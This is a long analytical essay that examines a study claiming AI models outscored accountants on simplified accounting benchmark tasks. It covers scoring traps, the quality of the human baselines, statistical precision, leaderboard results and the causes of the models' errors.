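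Claude Opus 5 faced the same traps and had no colleagues to ask either, so these reasons can explain the gap between its score and the accountants' only to the extent that they lower people's scores more than models'.

### One missed number

Barton writes that the tasks contained hard-to-spot accounting requirements that compounded on one another.

A nonprofit runs a youth program and a food program in the same building, and its accountant has to divide December's shared costs between them by floor space. On the floor plan, the youth program has 60% of the building. But according to a note in November's board minutes, it will take over another room on 1 December, which raises its share to 70%. Eight of the ten figures in the answer table depend on that share.

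| Figure (invented) | Correct | If the accountant misses the note |
|---|---|---|
| Grants received | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Total shared costs | $13,000 | $13,000 |
| Rent, youth program | $7,000 | $6,000 |
| Rent, food program | $3,000 | $4,000 |
| Utilities, youth program | $1,050 | $900 |
| Utilities, food program | $450 | $600 |
| Insurance, youth program | $560 | $480 |
| Insurance, food program | $240 | $320 |
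| Cleaning, youth program | $490 | $420 |
| Cleaning, food program | $210 | $280 |

The accountant who misses the note makes one mistake and scores 20%, while a colleague who finds the note but miscopies both the grants and the cost of cleaning the food program's rooms makes two mistakes and scores 80%.

In an office, someone who noticed the first mistake could correct all eight figures by changing one cell in the spreadsheet. If nobody noticed, the nonprofit would charge the food program $1,300 too much, and a donor who had paid for food might want the money back. Kern and colleagues similarly point out that AI models can work out a correct intermediate answer, drop it, and produce a bad ledger entry. A score of 20% therefore reasonably reflects whether a manager could use the table, but it greatly understates how much of the work the accountant did properly.

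The study's tasks probably had more than one trap each, and missing any one of them would make the answer wrong. Suppose a figure depends on three hidden facts, and an accountant finds each of them 72% of the time. The accountant will get the figure right only about 37% of the time (0.72 × 0.72 × 0.72). GPT-5's score of 69% on the study tasks would correspond to finding each fact about 88% of the time, and Claude's 100% to finding all of them. On these assumptions, the accountants trail Claude by 63 points in the final score but by only 28 points in how often they find each fact.

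But compounding doesn't always make the accountants look worse than they were. In the nonprofit example, everyone who finds the note scores 100% and everyone else scores 20%, so an average of 37% would mean only about one in five found it.

The actual scores ranged from 0% to about 90%, as one would expect if a few missed facts caused most of the lost points. But apparently no attempt reached 100%, and some should have if each table had only one big trap. The scores fit better with several traps per task, or with one trap and some ordinary slips.

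Some of the slips may have come from instructions that an accountant would not normally get. In the law-firm task from the public sample, the solver must round all amounts to two decimal places but not round any intermediate values. Only the exact amount of $23,500 meets the rubric criterion for attorney fees. If a task like this involved a third of $60,000, an accountant who rounded the fraction to 33% would get $19,800 instead of $20,000 and fail a criterion like that one. Barton lists following instructions very closely among the skills models are best at.

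### What the task authors expected

The low average did not surprise the people who wrote the tasks. They expected a junior accountant to score 30% and a mid-level accountant to score 55%.

Whether the participants did better or worse than expected depends on whether they count as junior accountants. Barton calls them junior, and they scored about seven points above the prediction for that group. But many firms would consider a CPA with more than five years' experience mid-level or above, in which case the participants scored about 18 points below the prediction. The junior label makes more sense if many of them had mostly done audit or tax work.

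Even under the higher prediction, a mid-level accountant would fail 45% of the criteria. A finance director would soon replace an accountant whose monthly work was that poor, so the authors must have thought the test was much harder than the ordinary job. Barton doesn't say whether they made their predictions before seeing any results. If they did, the predictions are good evidence that the 12 participants were not unusually weak.

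### Working without colleagues

An accountant who worked at the nonprofit in the example might never need the board minutes, because they could have seen the youth program move into the new room or could ask someone about it. Barton says that removing coworkers and accumulated knowledge of the company made the tasks harder, and this probably hurt the accountants more than Claude. A model can read a large folder of unfamiliar files in minutes, while a person has to decide which ones to open.

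The Microsoft study of doctors raised the same problem, and its researchers described the test conditions in much more detail. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, gave each doctor a summary of a case, usually two or three sentences long. The doctor then asked questions and ordered tests through a chat window, and a language model with access to the full case file replied. Seventeen of the doctors worked in primary care and the other four were hospital generalists. The best of them diagnosed 41% of cases correctly, about twice the average.

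Nori and colleagues banned outside sources partly because the cases are online and a search could have turned up the answer. King and Nori (2025) give another reason in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, saying that the restrictions allowed "a fair comparison to raw human performance".

In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) object that textbooks and colleagues are core resources of modern medicine, and that 21 generalists are too few to support broad conclusions. The ban on textbooks also handicapped the AI system less, because its underlying model had presumably been trained on a great deal of medical writing.

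Mercor would have had less reason for such a ban. Its companies are fictional, so no search engine could have found the answers, and looking up an accounting rule would have been harmless.

Nori and colleagues set the doctors no time limit but asked each to complete as many cases as possible. The doctors averaged 11.8 minutes per case and about 36 cases each, or roughly seven hours of work. A doctor who wanted to get one of these difficult cases right would probably have spent much longer on it. Some of Mercor's participants may also have chosen to move on early, since half an hour isn't long to search a company's files, build a table and check it.

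A check like Microsoft's would help settle how fairly Mercor graded its accountants. Microsoft's in-house doctors reviewed the automatic grader's decisions on 56 diagnoses by humans and 56 by the AI system. They disagreed with the grader five times in all, and in four of those cases they thought it had been too strict.

Neither company reports results from a second group working under normal conditions, with access to reference books and colleagues. Comparing the two groups would have been the most direct way to measure how much the restrictions lowered the scores.

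### The experts who got nearly everything right

Other accountants have done very well on similar tasks. In the final check on the full benchmark, Benchek and colleagues had experts solve 20 tasks they had never seen, using only the request and the company's files. Their answers differed from the reference answers on 3 of 276 criteria, all in the same task. They therefore agreed on 98.9% of criteria on the full tasks, while the 12 accountants scored 37% on simplified ones.

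The experts had no inside knowledge of the companies either, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain a score as low as 37%. Benchek and colleagues say little else about how the experts worked, so several explanations for the difference remain possible.

Experience is an obvious possible explanation. The benchmark's creators had about twice as many years in the field as the 12 accountants, and the people who checked it may have too. The task authors expected a mid-level accountant to outscore a junior by 25 points, which suggests that experience matters a lot. But another 25 points would bring a senior accountant to only 80%.

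The experts may also have spent far longer on each task than the accountants did, since someone hired to verify a benchmark might reasonably spend a day on one. Pay could have added to this difference, especially if the experts hoped for more work from Mercor and the accountants got a flat fee.

What each group knew about the tasks may have mattered as much as time. The experts were looking for faults in a test, and they probably knew or guessed that its files contained deliberate contradictions. Someone who expects contradictions will read the board minutes, while someone who thinks this is an ordinary month may see a clear floor plan and use the 60% without checking further. Barton doesn't say what Mercor told the accountants about the contradictions.

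The last possibility is that 98.9% measures the quality of the tasks rather than the experts' accuracy. Benchek and colleagues ran the check to find errors in their tasks, and they describe the three differences as a "defect rate". If an expert missed a trap but agreed with the reference answer after seeing it, the team might not have counted that as a defect. However, they write that they observed no other disagreement, which suggests that they counted every difference.

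But the figure is surprisingly high for a raw comparison. When three experts graded the same AI answers for the benchmark, pairs of them agreed on an average of 92.8% of the criteria. It would be odd if experts agreed more often when solving a task from scratch than when marking the same answer, although a professional's clear answer may be easier to mark than a model's. A raw comparison would also mean that the experts found nearly everything. If each task had three traps in a chain, as in the earlier calculation, they would have to find about 98% of the traps to get 19 of 20 tasks completely right.

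The true figure for the experts may therefore be somewhat lower than 98.9%, but it is probably still far above 37%. Time, experience and knowing what to look for probably explain most of the difference.

All three can change a human baseline even if the tasks stay the same. *STREAM (ChemBio)* says researchers can underestimate people, just as they can underestimate a model, if they don't provide enough time, suitable tools and strong incentives. It asks researchers to report how long participants spent on a typical question and to disclose any signs of poor motivation.

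*TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems plan and interpret research experiments, has a far more demanding human baseline. The researchers recruited 24 people with direct experience of the subjects and paid each to spend between 4 and 16 hours reading about the field before starting. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human score. Mercor's accountants would have set a much higher baseline under that rule, since their best attempts reached about 90%. An average is more useful to a company that wants to know what to expect from a typical accountant, while the best attempt better shows what a person can do.

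### Are these tasks beyond what one person can do?

Barton also concludes that benchmark writers in general keep making tasks harder so that models will fail some of them. Writing such tasks is becoming more difficult. In *OpenAI’s Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers*, Palazzolo spoke to an expert who could once write three or four linguistics tasks a week that OpenAI's o3 failed, but who found it harder to write tasks that GPT-5 could not do.

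Some tasks now take many experts tens of hours to build, and Barton argues that one person could not complete them without similar time and help. Barton's post shows the tasks people can do and the tasks AI can do as two overlapping circles. Benchmark tasks used to fall in the overlap, but they have moved toward the AI side, and many are now outside the human circle. Barton uses the accounting tasks as an example.

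Barton thinks this shift makes sense because work that only AI can do in full is likely to be among the most valuable. Cars, for example, are useful because they carry people at 60 miles an hour, far faster than anyone can run. Benchmarks should therefore focus less on how well AI does existing human work and more on tasks that used to be impossible or too expensive.

These tasks are a poor example of that, although it may be true of benchmarks in general. The time it takes to build a task is a weak guide to how long it takes to solve. About 14 experts worked on each of the benchmark's companies, and much of their effort went into inventing the business and making its files consistent. The person solving a task only has to find and read the relevant files.

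The expert check is more direct evidence against Barton's claim. One person working from the files apparently solved each of the 20 tasks, and 19 of the answers matched the reference on every criterion. The best AI model at the time got a perfect score on fewer than one in ten of the benchmark's tasks in a single attempt. So in July, most of the full tasks belonged inside the diagram's human circle and outside its AI circle, the opposite of what it shows. Even if the team compared the experts' answers leniently, it would have had to overlook a great many mistakes to reverse that result. The simplified tasks should be easier still for a person with enough time.

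Barton's claim is also somewhat at odds with the purpose of the benchmark, which Benchek and colleagues present as a test of the everyday work of bookkeepers and staff accountants. Each trap may be realistic by itself, as the task author said, but a real company would rarely have so many in one small piece of work.

Real companies also seldom rely on one person's first attempt. Nori and colleagues raise the same issue in medicine, asking whether researchers should compare an AI system with one doctor or a whole hospital team. A reviewer who knew the nonprofit would probably have caught the 60%, so the accountants' 37% reflects the quality of a first draft more than that of finished accounts.

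The comparison with cars works better as an argument about cost. A person can walk 60 miles in about 20 hours, but hardly anyone would commute that way. If an expert needs four hours for one of the full tasks, the work costs about $160 at the median accountant's wage, and many companies would pay that. At 40 hours it would cost $1,600, and most companies would probably accept a model's occasional errors instead. Benchek and colleagues don't report how long their experts took.

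## How much can twelve accountants and four tasks show?

People could use the study to support narrow or broad claims. The narrowest is that Claude beat these 12 accountants on these four tasks. A broader claim, close to Barton's, is that AI models beat junior accountants at similar tasks. The broadest is that AI models beat CPAs at accounting.

The smallest claim needs only accurate grading and enough repeat runs to rule out luck. The claim about junior accountants also needs fair samples of both junior accountants and tasks. To show that models beat CPAs at accounting, Mercor would have to test a cross-section of CPAs on the full range of their work. Benchek and colleagues left much of that work out of the benchmark, including tax, audit, external reporting, work in several currencies, and consolidation (combining the accounts of related companies). Barton doesn't make the largest claim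 and warns that the tasks tested only some of an accountant's skills.

### What 20 perfect attempts show

A slightly unreliable model could get 20 perfect scores in a row by luck. If Claude had a 95% chance of a perfect score each time, it would get 20 in a row about 36% of the time. With a 90% chance, it would do so 12% of the time, and with an 86% chance, only 5% of the time. So at the usual 95% confidence level, Claude's true rate of perfect scores on these four tasks is above about 86%.

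This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which is reasonable if each run starts with no memory of the others. The 86% is an average over the four scenarios. If Claude did each scenario five times, its five perfect scores on, say, the lease schedule would show only that it gets that task completely right more than about 55% of the time. An attempt with one wrong figure counts as a failure here but could still meet 90% of the criteria, so Claude's average score on these tasks is probably well above 86%.

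Running Claude another thousand times on the same four tasks would show little about how it handles different ones, because the sample would still contain only four tasks. A model that could solve only half of all such tasks would still solve all four randomly chosen ones about once in 16 tries. At 95% confidence, solving four out of four shows only that Claude can solve more than about 47% of tasks of this kind.

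Even that assumes a random sample, and Mercor probably didn't choose the four scenarios at random. Barton's post doesn't say how they were picked. If Mercor chose tasks that were easy to turn into a table of figures, they may suit a model better than most accounting work does.

Still, 47% could be far better than the accountants. It refers to tasks solved completely, and the accountants apparently solved none completely.

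The July results suggest how imprecise an average from a few tasks can be. Claude Fable 5's average of 56.4% on the full benchmark had a 95% confidence interval of 52.7% to 60.2%, or about four points either way. Benchek and colleagues calculated the interval by repeatedly drawing 160 tasks at random from the benchmark, allowing duplicates, and recording how much the average varied. The interval's width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so with four tasks instead of 160, it would be about 24 points either way.

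Rankings can also change with the choice of tasks. Muse Spark 1.1 came second of nine models on the full benchmark but fourth on the 10 public tasks, which all came from the law firm. Claude Opus 4.8 scored almost five points lower than Muse Spark 1.1 on the full set but more than nine points higher on the public tasks. Benchek and colleagues say their benchmark has limited statistical power, even with 160 tasks.

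### How precise is the 37%?

Another 12 accountants would have produced a different average. How different depends on how much accountants' scores vary. The standard deviation measures this variation and is roughly the typical distance between one person's score and the group's average. Barton's post gives the range of scores but not the standard deviation, so the table below uses several possible values. The second column is the 95% confidence interval for the average that all similar accountants would get on these four tasks.

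| Assumed standard deviation between accountants | Interval for the true average |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 31% to 43% |
| 20 points | 24% to 50% |
| 30 points | 18% to 56% |
| 46 points | 8% to 66% |

For the second row, dividing 20 by the square root of 12 gives a standard error of 5.8 points. Multiplying that by 2.2, the usual factor for a sample of 12, gives a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

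The last row is close to the widest spread that the reported scores allow. It would require five accountants to average 90% and the other seven to average zero. The formula is only approximate for such a group, but the top of the interval is still far below Claude's 100%, so bad luck in the choice of accountants can't explain the gap. The 37% average is much less certain, and the true average could easily be 25% or 50%.

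This makes the date when models overtook accountants less certain than the models' lead today. Suppose OpenAI's o3, which scored above the accountants' average, got 45%. It would be ahead of accountants who average 37% but behind accountants who average 50%. In the second case, models overtook accountants later, perhaps with GPT-5, which scored 69%.

All 12 accountants did worse than Claude. If Mercor had drawn them at random from all junior accountants, this count alone, regardless of the size of the scores, would show with 95% confidence that more than 78% of junior accountants would do worse than Claude on these tasks. Up to about one in five might still match or beat it.

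Mercor could have learned more from the same amount of human work by giving each accountant a different set of four tasks, for 48 in all, instead of having everyone repeat the same four. If Claude had solved every one, the 47% in the earlier calculation would have risen to 94%. But some accountants would have drawn easier tasks than others, which would have made the accountants harder to compare. Mercor would also have had to simplify another 44 tasks.

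### "CPAs" or "junior accountants"?

Barton's page describes the same 12 people in two ways. In its headline, AI outperforms "Junior Accountants", while the title it gives browsers and search engines is "AI vs. Accountants: Frontier Models Outscore CPAs".

Barton doesn't explain the "junior" label in the post. At a large accounting firm, someone with five and a half years' experience usually spends part of the week reviewing juniors' work.

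The participants' experience may have varied widely around the average of five and a half years. If two of them had 20 years' experience and the other ten had a little over two and a half, the average would be the same, and "junior" would be a fair description of most of the group.

The label describes the work more accurately than the people who did it. Justin Judd, the finance chief of the HR software company BambooHR, said in an interview published by Fortune (2026) that companies have traditionally had a clear idea of what junior accountants do, such as entering data and building basic models. Finding numbers in a folder and putting them in a table is similar work. So the study is probably most accurately summarized as AI beating qualified accountants at junior accountants' work.

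The label also affects what readers are likely to conclude. "CPAs" makes the opponents sound stronger and suggests that the result covers the whole profession. "Junior accountants" sounds more modest but suggests that senior accountants would have done better. The task authors expected that, but Mercor didn't report testing senior accountants as a separate group. Comparing experience with scores wouldn't have shown much either, because with 12 people a correlation must be stronger than about 0.58 to be statistically significant.

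How Mercor found the participants matters as much as what it calls them. Barton says only that Mercor "hired" them. They may well have come from its own pool of contractors, who have no set hours. Some work 10 hours a week and others 40 or more, according to Fortune (2026). A pool like this would include people between jobs and people who do this work after a full day at the office. It might have fewer accountants who close books for a living, since they are busy at the start of every month. But Mercor screens its applicants, so its contractors could be better than average. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

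### The study as a human baseline

Weak human baselines are common. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines and argued that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to reliably measure differences between people and AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites their work for the complaint that developers report models scoring "above human average" without clearly defining how expert the humans were. The same complaint applies to the "junior" label.

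Judging by Barton's post, sampling is the weakest part of Mercor's baseline. Barton gives the participants' qualifications and average experience but doesn't say how Mercor chose them, what jobs they held, or how many had recently closed a set of books.

Twelve accountants are enough to establish a gap of 63 points, but far too few to estimate their average score precisely. With a standard deviation of 30 points, the average for a group of 12 would be accurate to within 19 points, compared with about three points for the roughly 300 accountants planned for the *Human + AI in Accounting* experiment. A firm that wanted to know whether AI was slightly better or slightly worse than its staff would need a sample closer to 300.

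Incentives affect how many people give up as well as how carefully they check their answers, so it matters how a study scores unfinished work. In July, Benchek and colleagues gave a model zero on every criterion if it failed to submit an answer, but excluded runs that failed for technical reasons. If Mercor also gave people zero for missing answers, and six of the 48 attempts were blank because someone lost patience or ran out of time, the average for the work accountants handed in would be about 42% rather than 37%. The difference is modest, but it would matter to an employer, who can usually distinguish unfinished work from wrong answers.

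Equal conditions are hard to achieve because even the instructions can favor one side. In the July experiments with spending limits, Benchek and colleagues told a model that if it ran out of tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), it should "submit what you have for partial credit". An accountant who knows that blanks and wrong answers are scored the same will fill in every cell, but one who doesn't may leave out a figure that the files don't clearly support, as a careful accountant should at work. It would help to know what Mercor told the participants about scoring.

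Barton's post discloses more than many benchmark reports but still leaves out a lot. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on tests of models that work with images and text. Of the 49 that gave a human baseline, only one stated a time limit for the people taking the test. Barton's post gives the range of times that most attempts took and the task authors' predictions. It links to a longer paper but doesn't offer the scenarios or the accountants' answers for download.

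### Mercor's commercial interest

Mercor sells tests and training data to AI companies, including Anthropic, and wants finance departments as clients, so it has a financial stake in how people read the study.

But the result is partly bad for a company that sells tests, because clients have little further use for tasks that several models get completely right. Barton's argument for harder benchmarks may be correct, but it is also convenient for Mercor, which employs the experts who would write the new tasks.

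Favoritism toward Anthropic is an unlikely explanation for the result, since other recent frontier models did about as well.

Barton also says the results don't mean accountants are replaceable. He includes details that weaken the headline, such as the task authors' low expectations and the comment blaming the conditions and the scoring. A company that only wanted an advertisement would have left most of this out.

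These caveats deserve some credit, but they could do more to correct the impression. None of them appears in the headline or the search title, which are all that many people will read. The caveats also mostly concern what the scores mean for accountants' jobs. The post includes no warning that four other tasks might have produced a different result.

The harder problem is that Mercor made every important decision itself. It wrote and simplified the tasks, hired the accountants, and changed the question after finding that models scored perfectly. Barton is open about that change, and choosing a convenient question afterwards could hardly create a gap this large on its own. But if the accountants had averaged 95%, Mercor might have published nothing, and nobody outside the company would have known. *Human + AI in Accounting* was listed in a public registry, which reduces this risk by making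 it harder to withhold an unwelcome result unnoticed.

Mercor has a good reason to keep its benchmark tasks private, since AI developers could train models on them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* suggests that when a test contains dangerous information, the developer show the details to an independent third party and publish a statement from that party. Mercor could do the same by letting an outside accountant read the instructions and regrade some of the tables.

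### Criticism and replication

In the two months since the study came out, no independent team appears to have repeated it or published a detailed critique of its methods, and Mercor doesn't appear to have publicly replied to any critic. Digits, an accounting software company, got a similar result in its own comparison on a different kind of work. According to Insightful Accountant's *Digits releases latest edition of their Beyond the AI Hype benchmark*, five general-purpose models did better than outsourced accountants at categorizing 2,000 transactions.

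Digits has a more direct conflict of interest than Mercor, because its own product was in the test and came first, with 97.8%. Its sample of 2,000 transactions is also effectively smaller than that, because they came from only four businesses, and a model that has learned how one business treats payments to a certain supplier will probably get all of those payments right. The results may therefore be a poor guide to accuracy at other businesses.

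An outside researcher could run a better check without Mercor's permission, because Mercor has published the law firm's files, 10 tasks with their rubrics, and the software it uses to run the models. Thirty accountants could each do four of the tasks for about $25,000, assuming three hours per task at $70 an hour. The researcher could recruit people who close books every month, give half of them a bonus for accuracy, and publish every answer.

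The models' scores in such a study would be harder to trust, because the tasks have been public since July and newer models may have trained on them. The accountants' scores wouldn't have this problem as long as they couldn't look up the rubrics. The law firm was the easiest of the 11 companies Mercor kept, so if experienced accountants with plenty of time still averaged around 37%, it would be much harder to blame the low scores in Mercor's study on its choice of people or their working conditions.

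## Why do the same models fall short on the full benchmark?

Claude Opus 5 got everything right in the October study, but in late September 2026 it scored 54.5% on the full benchmark. The gap comes from what Mercor removed to simplify the tasks, its choice of four tasks, or both.

The 54.5% is also a generous figure, because it includes credit for partly correct answers.

### Partial credit and complete answers

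Mercor reports four measures of how well a model does. Suppose a model tries each of four tasks eight times, and each task has 10 criteria.

| Task (invented) | Criteria met in the eight attempts | Average score | Fully correct attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the bank balance | 10 every time | 100% | 8 |
| Record a missing legal bill | 10 twice, 6 the other six times | 70% | 2 |
| Explain an overspend on travel | 9 every time | 90% | 0 |
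| Build an insurance schedule | 2 every time | 20% | 0 |

- The mean criteria score is the average of the four average scores, which is 70%.
- Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is completely right. Ten of the 32 attempts were, so it is about 31%.
- Pass@8 is the share of tasks that the model got completely right at least once in eight attempts. That happened on two of the four tasks, so it is 50%.
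- Pass^8 is the share that it got completely right all eight times, which is 25%.

The mean criteria score is useful for comparing models because it separates a model that nearly solves a task from one that makes no progress. But it is a poor measure of whether anyone could use the answers. For example, the model above scores 90% on the travel task even though it never gets the task right.

Pass@8 suits work where a correct answer is easy to recognize, such as finding the password to a locked file. In accounting, someone with eight different answers would have to redo much of the work to know which to keep. Pass^8 is the closest of the four to what a company needs if nobody is going to check the answers, although it is harsh, because one missing detail in one of the eight attempts fails the task.

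### The July scores

Benchek and colleagues ran nine models eight times on each of the 160 tasks, with these results.

| Model | Mean criteria score | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.4% | 9.5% | 20.1% | 1.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 52.6% | 7.7% | 21.5% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.5% | 8.4% | 17.9% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.0% | 4.1% | 13.7% | 0.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.7% | 4.0% | 14.5% | 0% |
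| Grok 4.5 | 40.8% | 4.1% | 13.8% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 37.0% | 2.9% | 11.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.4% | 2.6% | 9.4% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 24.4% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 0% |

Claude Fable 5 met more than half of the criteria but got fewer than one task in ten completely right on a single attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most consistent model, solved 2.6% of the tasks (about four) on all eight attempts. The next two models each did so for 1.9% (about three), so GPT-5.6 Sol's lead in consistency is one task.

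Fable 5's failures were concentrated in certain tasks. In eight attempts at each task, it solved about 20% of the tasks at least once. If it had had the same 9.5% chance on every task, it would have solved about 55%. It succeeded in just under half of its attempts on the tasks it ever solved and never succeeded on the other 80%, so trying again helps on only a minority of tasks.

On 93 of the 160 tasks (58%), no model produced a full solution in any attempt. But Kern and colleagues report that at least one model earned some credit on more than 95% of the tasks, so models usually made some progress before going wrong. The unsolved tasks weren't simply broken. Independent experts had solved 19 of 20 full tasks without a disagreement, and if those 20 were typical, no model fully solved about 12 of them.

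The models also failed on different tasks. Fable 5 solved 16 tasks that Muse Spark never did, and Muse Spark solved 18 that Fable 5 never did. Together, the nine models solved 67 tasks at least once, twice as many as any single model. A company can't easily take advantage of this, since it would first have to know which model's answer to trust.

Schedules and accruals were the hardest work for almost every model. Fable 5 scored 51.0% on them, compared with 59.4% on reconciliations. The newest models can complete some schedules, since one of the four tasks in the October study was a lease schedule and Claude Opus 5 got it right every time.

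### Scores since July

The scores have risen quickly. By late September, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 61.8%. By November, according to Mercor's overview of its tests, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led with 71.5%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 70.7%, and Claude Fable 5.2 had 70.4%. These three are effectively tied, since a 1.2-point gap between second and third place in July was not statistically significant, even with more tasks.

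The November scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because Mercor cut the number of tasks from 160 to 100. Mercor doesn't explain the cut on its leaderboard page, but it may have removed tasks that had faults, cost too much to run, or did little to separate the models.

Mercor's choice of which 60 tasks to remove could greatly affect the scores. If a model averaged 56% on the original 160 tasks but only 35% on the 60 removed, it would score about 69% on the remaining 100 without having improved. If Mercor instead removed the tasks that models found easiest, the real improvement since July would be larger than it looks.

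The original set had 2,186 criteria and the new one has 1,475. If Mercor left the other rubrics alone, the 60 missing tasks had about 12 criteria each, a little below the old average of 13.7. Schedules and accruals tasks have the shortest rubrics, so Mercor may have removed more of those than of other kinds. But this would explain very little of the rise. Even with all of those removed, Fable 5's July score would have been only about two points higher.

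The grader's penalty for hedged answers may also be new, since Benchek and colleagues don't mention it in the July paper. If so, it would tend to lower recent scores. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* lists audit workpapers and tax treatment among the test's contents, though the July set included neither. It also dates the test's release to March 2026, four months too early, so its entry for the test is probably wrong.

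Running one of the July models on the new 100 tasks would be the clearest way to measure the progress. It is safe to say that models have improved, since Opus 5.5 was already ahead of the July leader in September, but without such a score, it is uncertain whether they improved by 15 points.

Mercor's written summary of the newer results doesn't include a Pass^8 score for Gemini 4 Argon, but it reports that the best models fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try. Argon's Pass^8 must also be small, because a model can't solve more tasks on all eight attempts than it solves on an average attempt.

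Models have become more consistent in other kinds of professional work than in accounting. In a September post about an updated version of APEX-Agents, its test of tasks in banking, law and consulting, Mercor (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra solved 56.3% of the tasks in all four of its attempts. Succeeding in four attempts is easier than succeeding in eight, and the tasks are different, but none of the July models could have come close to such a figure on accounting. Mercor also described how a model would search for information and untangle a messy set of messages in one run, but not even look for the figures it needed in another.

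### What went wrong in 74 failed attempts

Benchek and colleagues sorted 74 low-scoring attempts by the three best July models according to cause. Accountants helped draw up the list of possible causes, and a language model assigned each failure to one of them.

| Main cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | 53 |
| Finding information | 10 |
| Following instructions | 8 |
| Planning and checking its own work | 3 |
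| Using tools | 0 |

Reasoning errors accounted for 72% of the failures. They were the largest category for all three models, at 79% for Fable 5, 75% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for Muse Spark.

In this scheme, a reasoning failure means that the model had the right information but drew the wrong conclusion from it. The largest group, with 22 cases, involved faulty non-numerical logic. In another 16, the model understood the data but filtered or combined it incorrectly. In seven, it worked something out correctly and later dropped or contradicted it. None of the 74 fell into the scheme's category for plain calculation errors.

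The clearest example involves a restricted donation, which nonprofits keep separate in their accounts. When the restriction ends, the accountant "releases" the money by moving it into the funds the organization can spend freely. The restriction normally ends because the nonprofit has spent the money as the donor asked. Using it for something else usually takes the donor's permission.

In the task, a nonprofit held a restricted balance of $15,000 that could be released only with the donor's written authorization. Fable 5 found a program director's report, treated it as that authorization, and released the money.

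The model read the document and did the arithmetic correctly, but it was wrong about who can lift a restriction. A program director normally works for the nonprofit and can't waive a donor's conditions, even if the report is clear that the program no longer needs the money. Because of this mistake, the accounts would have shown $15,000 as available for rent or salaries when the nonprofit had no right to spend it on either.

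The law-firm task also depended on a document that settled how to treat a payment, but Muse Spark failed because it never opened the document. A better search tool might have helped Muse Spark, but it would not have helped Fable 5.

GPT-5.6 Sol made a more technical mistake in a hotel task. It left out rooms that were out of order, although the task used a fixed number of room-nights. If a hotel has 100 rooms, it has 3,000 room-nights in a 30-day month, and $300,000 of room revenue comes to $100 per room-night. Leaving out five broken rooms reduces the total to 2,850 room-nights and raises the figure to about $105. A manager who saw only the final figure would probably accept it, because $105 looks plausible.

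On some tasks, more than one model made the same mistake. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both reported the floor area of one new lease as the total for the whole company. GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse Spark both took an incorrect cost difference from the same source when they moved unfinished goods into finished stock. If a company has one model check another's work, the two may agree because both made the same mistake.

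The exact percentages are uncertain. Benchek and colleagues don't report how often accountants agreed with the language model's labels, and each failure gets only one label, even though some, such as the law-firm answer, have more than one cause. With only 22 to 28 failures per model, the differences between the models are also imprecise. But a great many labels would have to be wrong to change the main finding, since reasoning failures outnumber all the others by more than two to one.

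Claude Opus 5 was not one of the three models, so it may have failed differently. But the three came from different companies and failed in much the same way, so a model released soon afterwards probably had similar trouble.

### Bigger budgets and a specialized harness

Letting models work for longer may help. Benchek and colleagues gave five models budgets of $1, $5, $10 and $50 per task. Fable 5 rose from 11.8% at $1 to 55.2% at $50, while Muse Spark started at 47.2% and gained less than five percentage points by $50.

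Most of that difference comes from price. A dollar bought Fable 5 about 71,000 tokens and Muse Spark about 645,000, so at the lowest budget Fable 5 often ran out of tokens before it had read the files. It scored zero on 38.8% of the tasks. Once the models had enough tokens to finish, extra money helped much less. At the $50 limit, they used only about 65% of their budgets on average.

Under any given token limit, models tended to score lower on the tasks where they used more tokens. This doesn't show that using more tokens lowers scores, because hard tasks take longer and also go wrong more often. But three models did slightly worse with no limit than with a limit of 5 million tokens, perhaps because a visible limit led them to settle on an answer.

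The experiment also shows how much the models' cost advantage depends on the difficulty of the work. At the $50 limit, Fable 5 cost an average of $32.36 per attempt, or roughly $4.30 for each criterion it met. Muse Spark cost $5.25 per attempt, or about $0.74 per criterion. In the October study, Claude Opus 5 cost only $0.21 per criterion. The accountants' $10.35 per criterion is higher than any of these, but it comes from the simplified tasks, and their cost on the full ones would presumably have been higher. According to Mercor, the most expensive model on the current leaderboard does no better than others that cost far less.

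Better software around the model might also help. Mercor and Ramp built a harness that imitates the one Ramp uses for its accounting agents. It blocks a model from repeating a request, checks requests before carrying them out, and lets the model hand parts of the job to copies of itself that work in parallel. Only one process at a time can change the records.

Across eight models, scores averaged 1.2 points higher with the accounting harness than with Mercor's standard harness. Most of that gain came from Grok 4.5, which rose from 40.8% to 48.3%. Without it, the average gain was 0.3 points. Fable 5 and Muse Spark did slightly worse with the accounting harness, although those differences were small enough to be chance.

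This fits the failure analysis, since a harness mainly helps a model find files and use tools, and the best models already did that well. Software might still help in other ways. Kern and colleagues point out that the experiment left out much of Ramp's real product, including its accounting skills, memory and controls. A system that kept a record of how a nonprofit had handled its restricted gifts in earlier months, or that blocked the release of a gift without a letter from the donor on file, might have prevented the $15,000 mistake.

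### What the simplification may have removed

Barton calls the study tasks "medium-length" and "well-defined", and both descriptions suggest what Mercor changed.

The study's tasks were probably shorter than those in the full benchmark. Claude Opus 5 finished every attempt in under 10 minutes, whereas on the full tasks in July, Fable 5 averaged 22 minutes and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 44. The July runs used different models at the highest reasoning settings, so the comparison is only suggestive.

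Fewer steps would raise the score, but probably not to 100%. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, an answer that depends on 12 steps in a row will be right 54% of the time, close to Claude's score on the full benchmark. Cutting the 12 steps to three would raise that to 86%, but the chance of 20 perfect attempts would still be only about 5%. So Mercor probably also made the individual steps easier, or chose tasks without the steps that Claude gets wrong.

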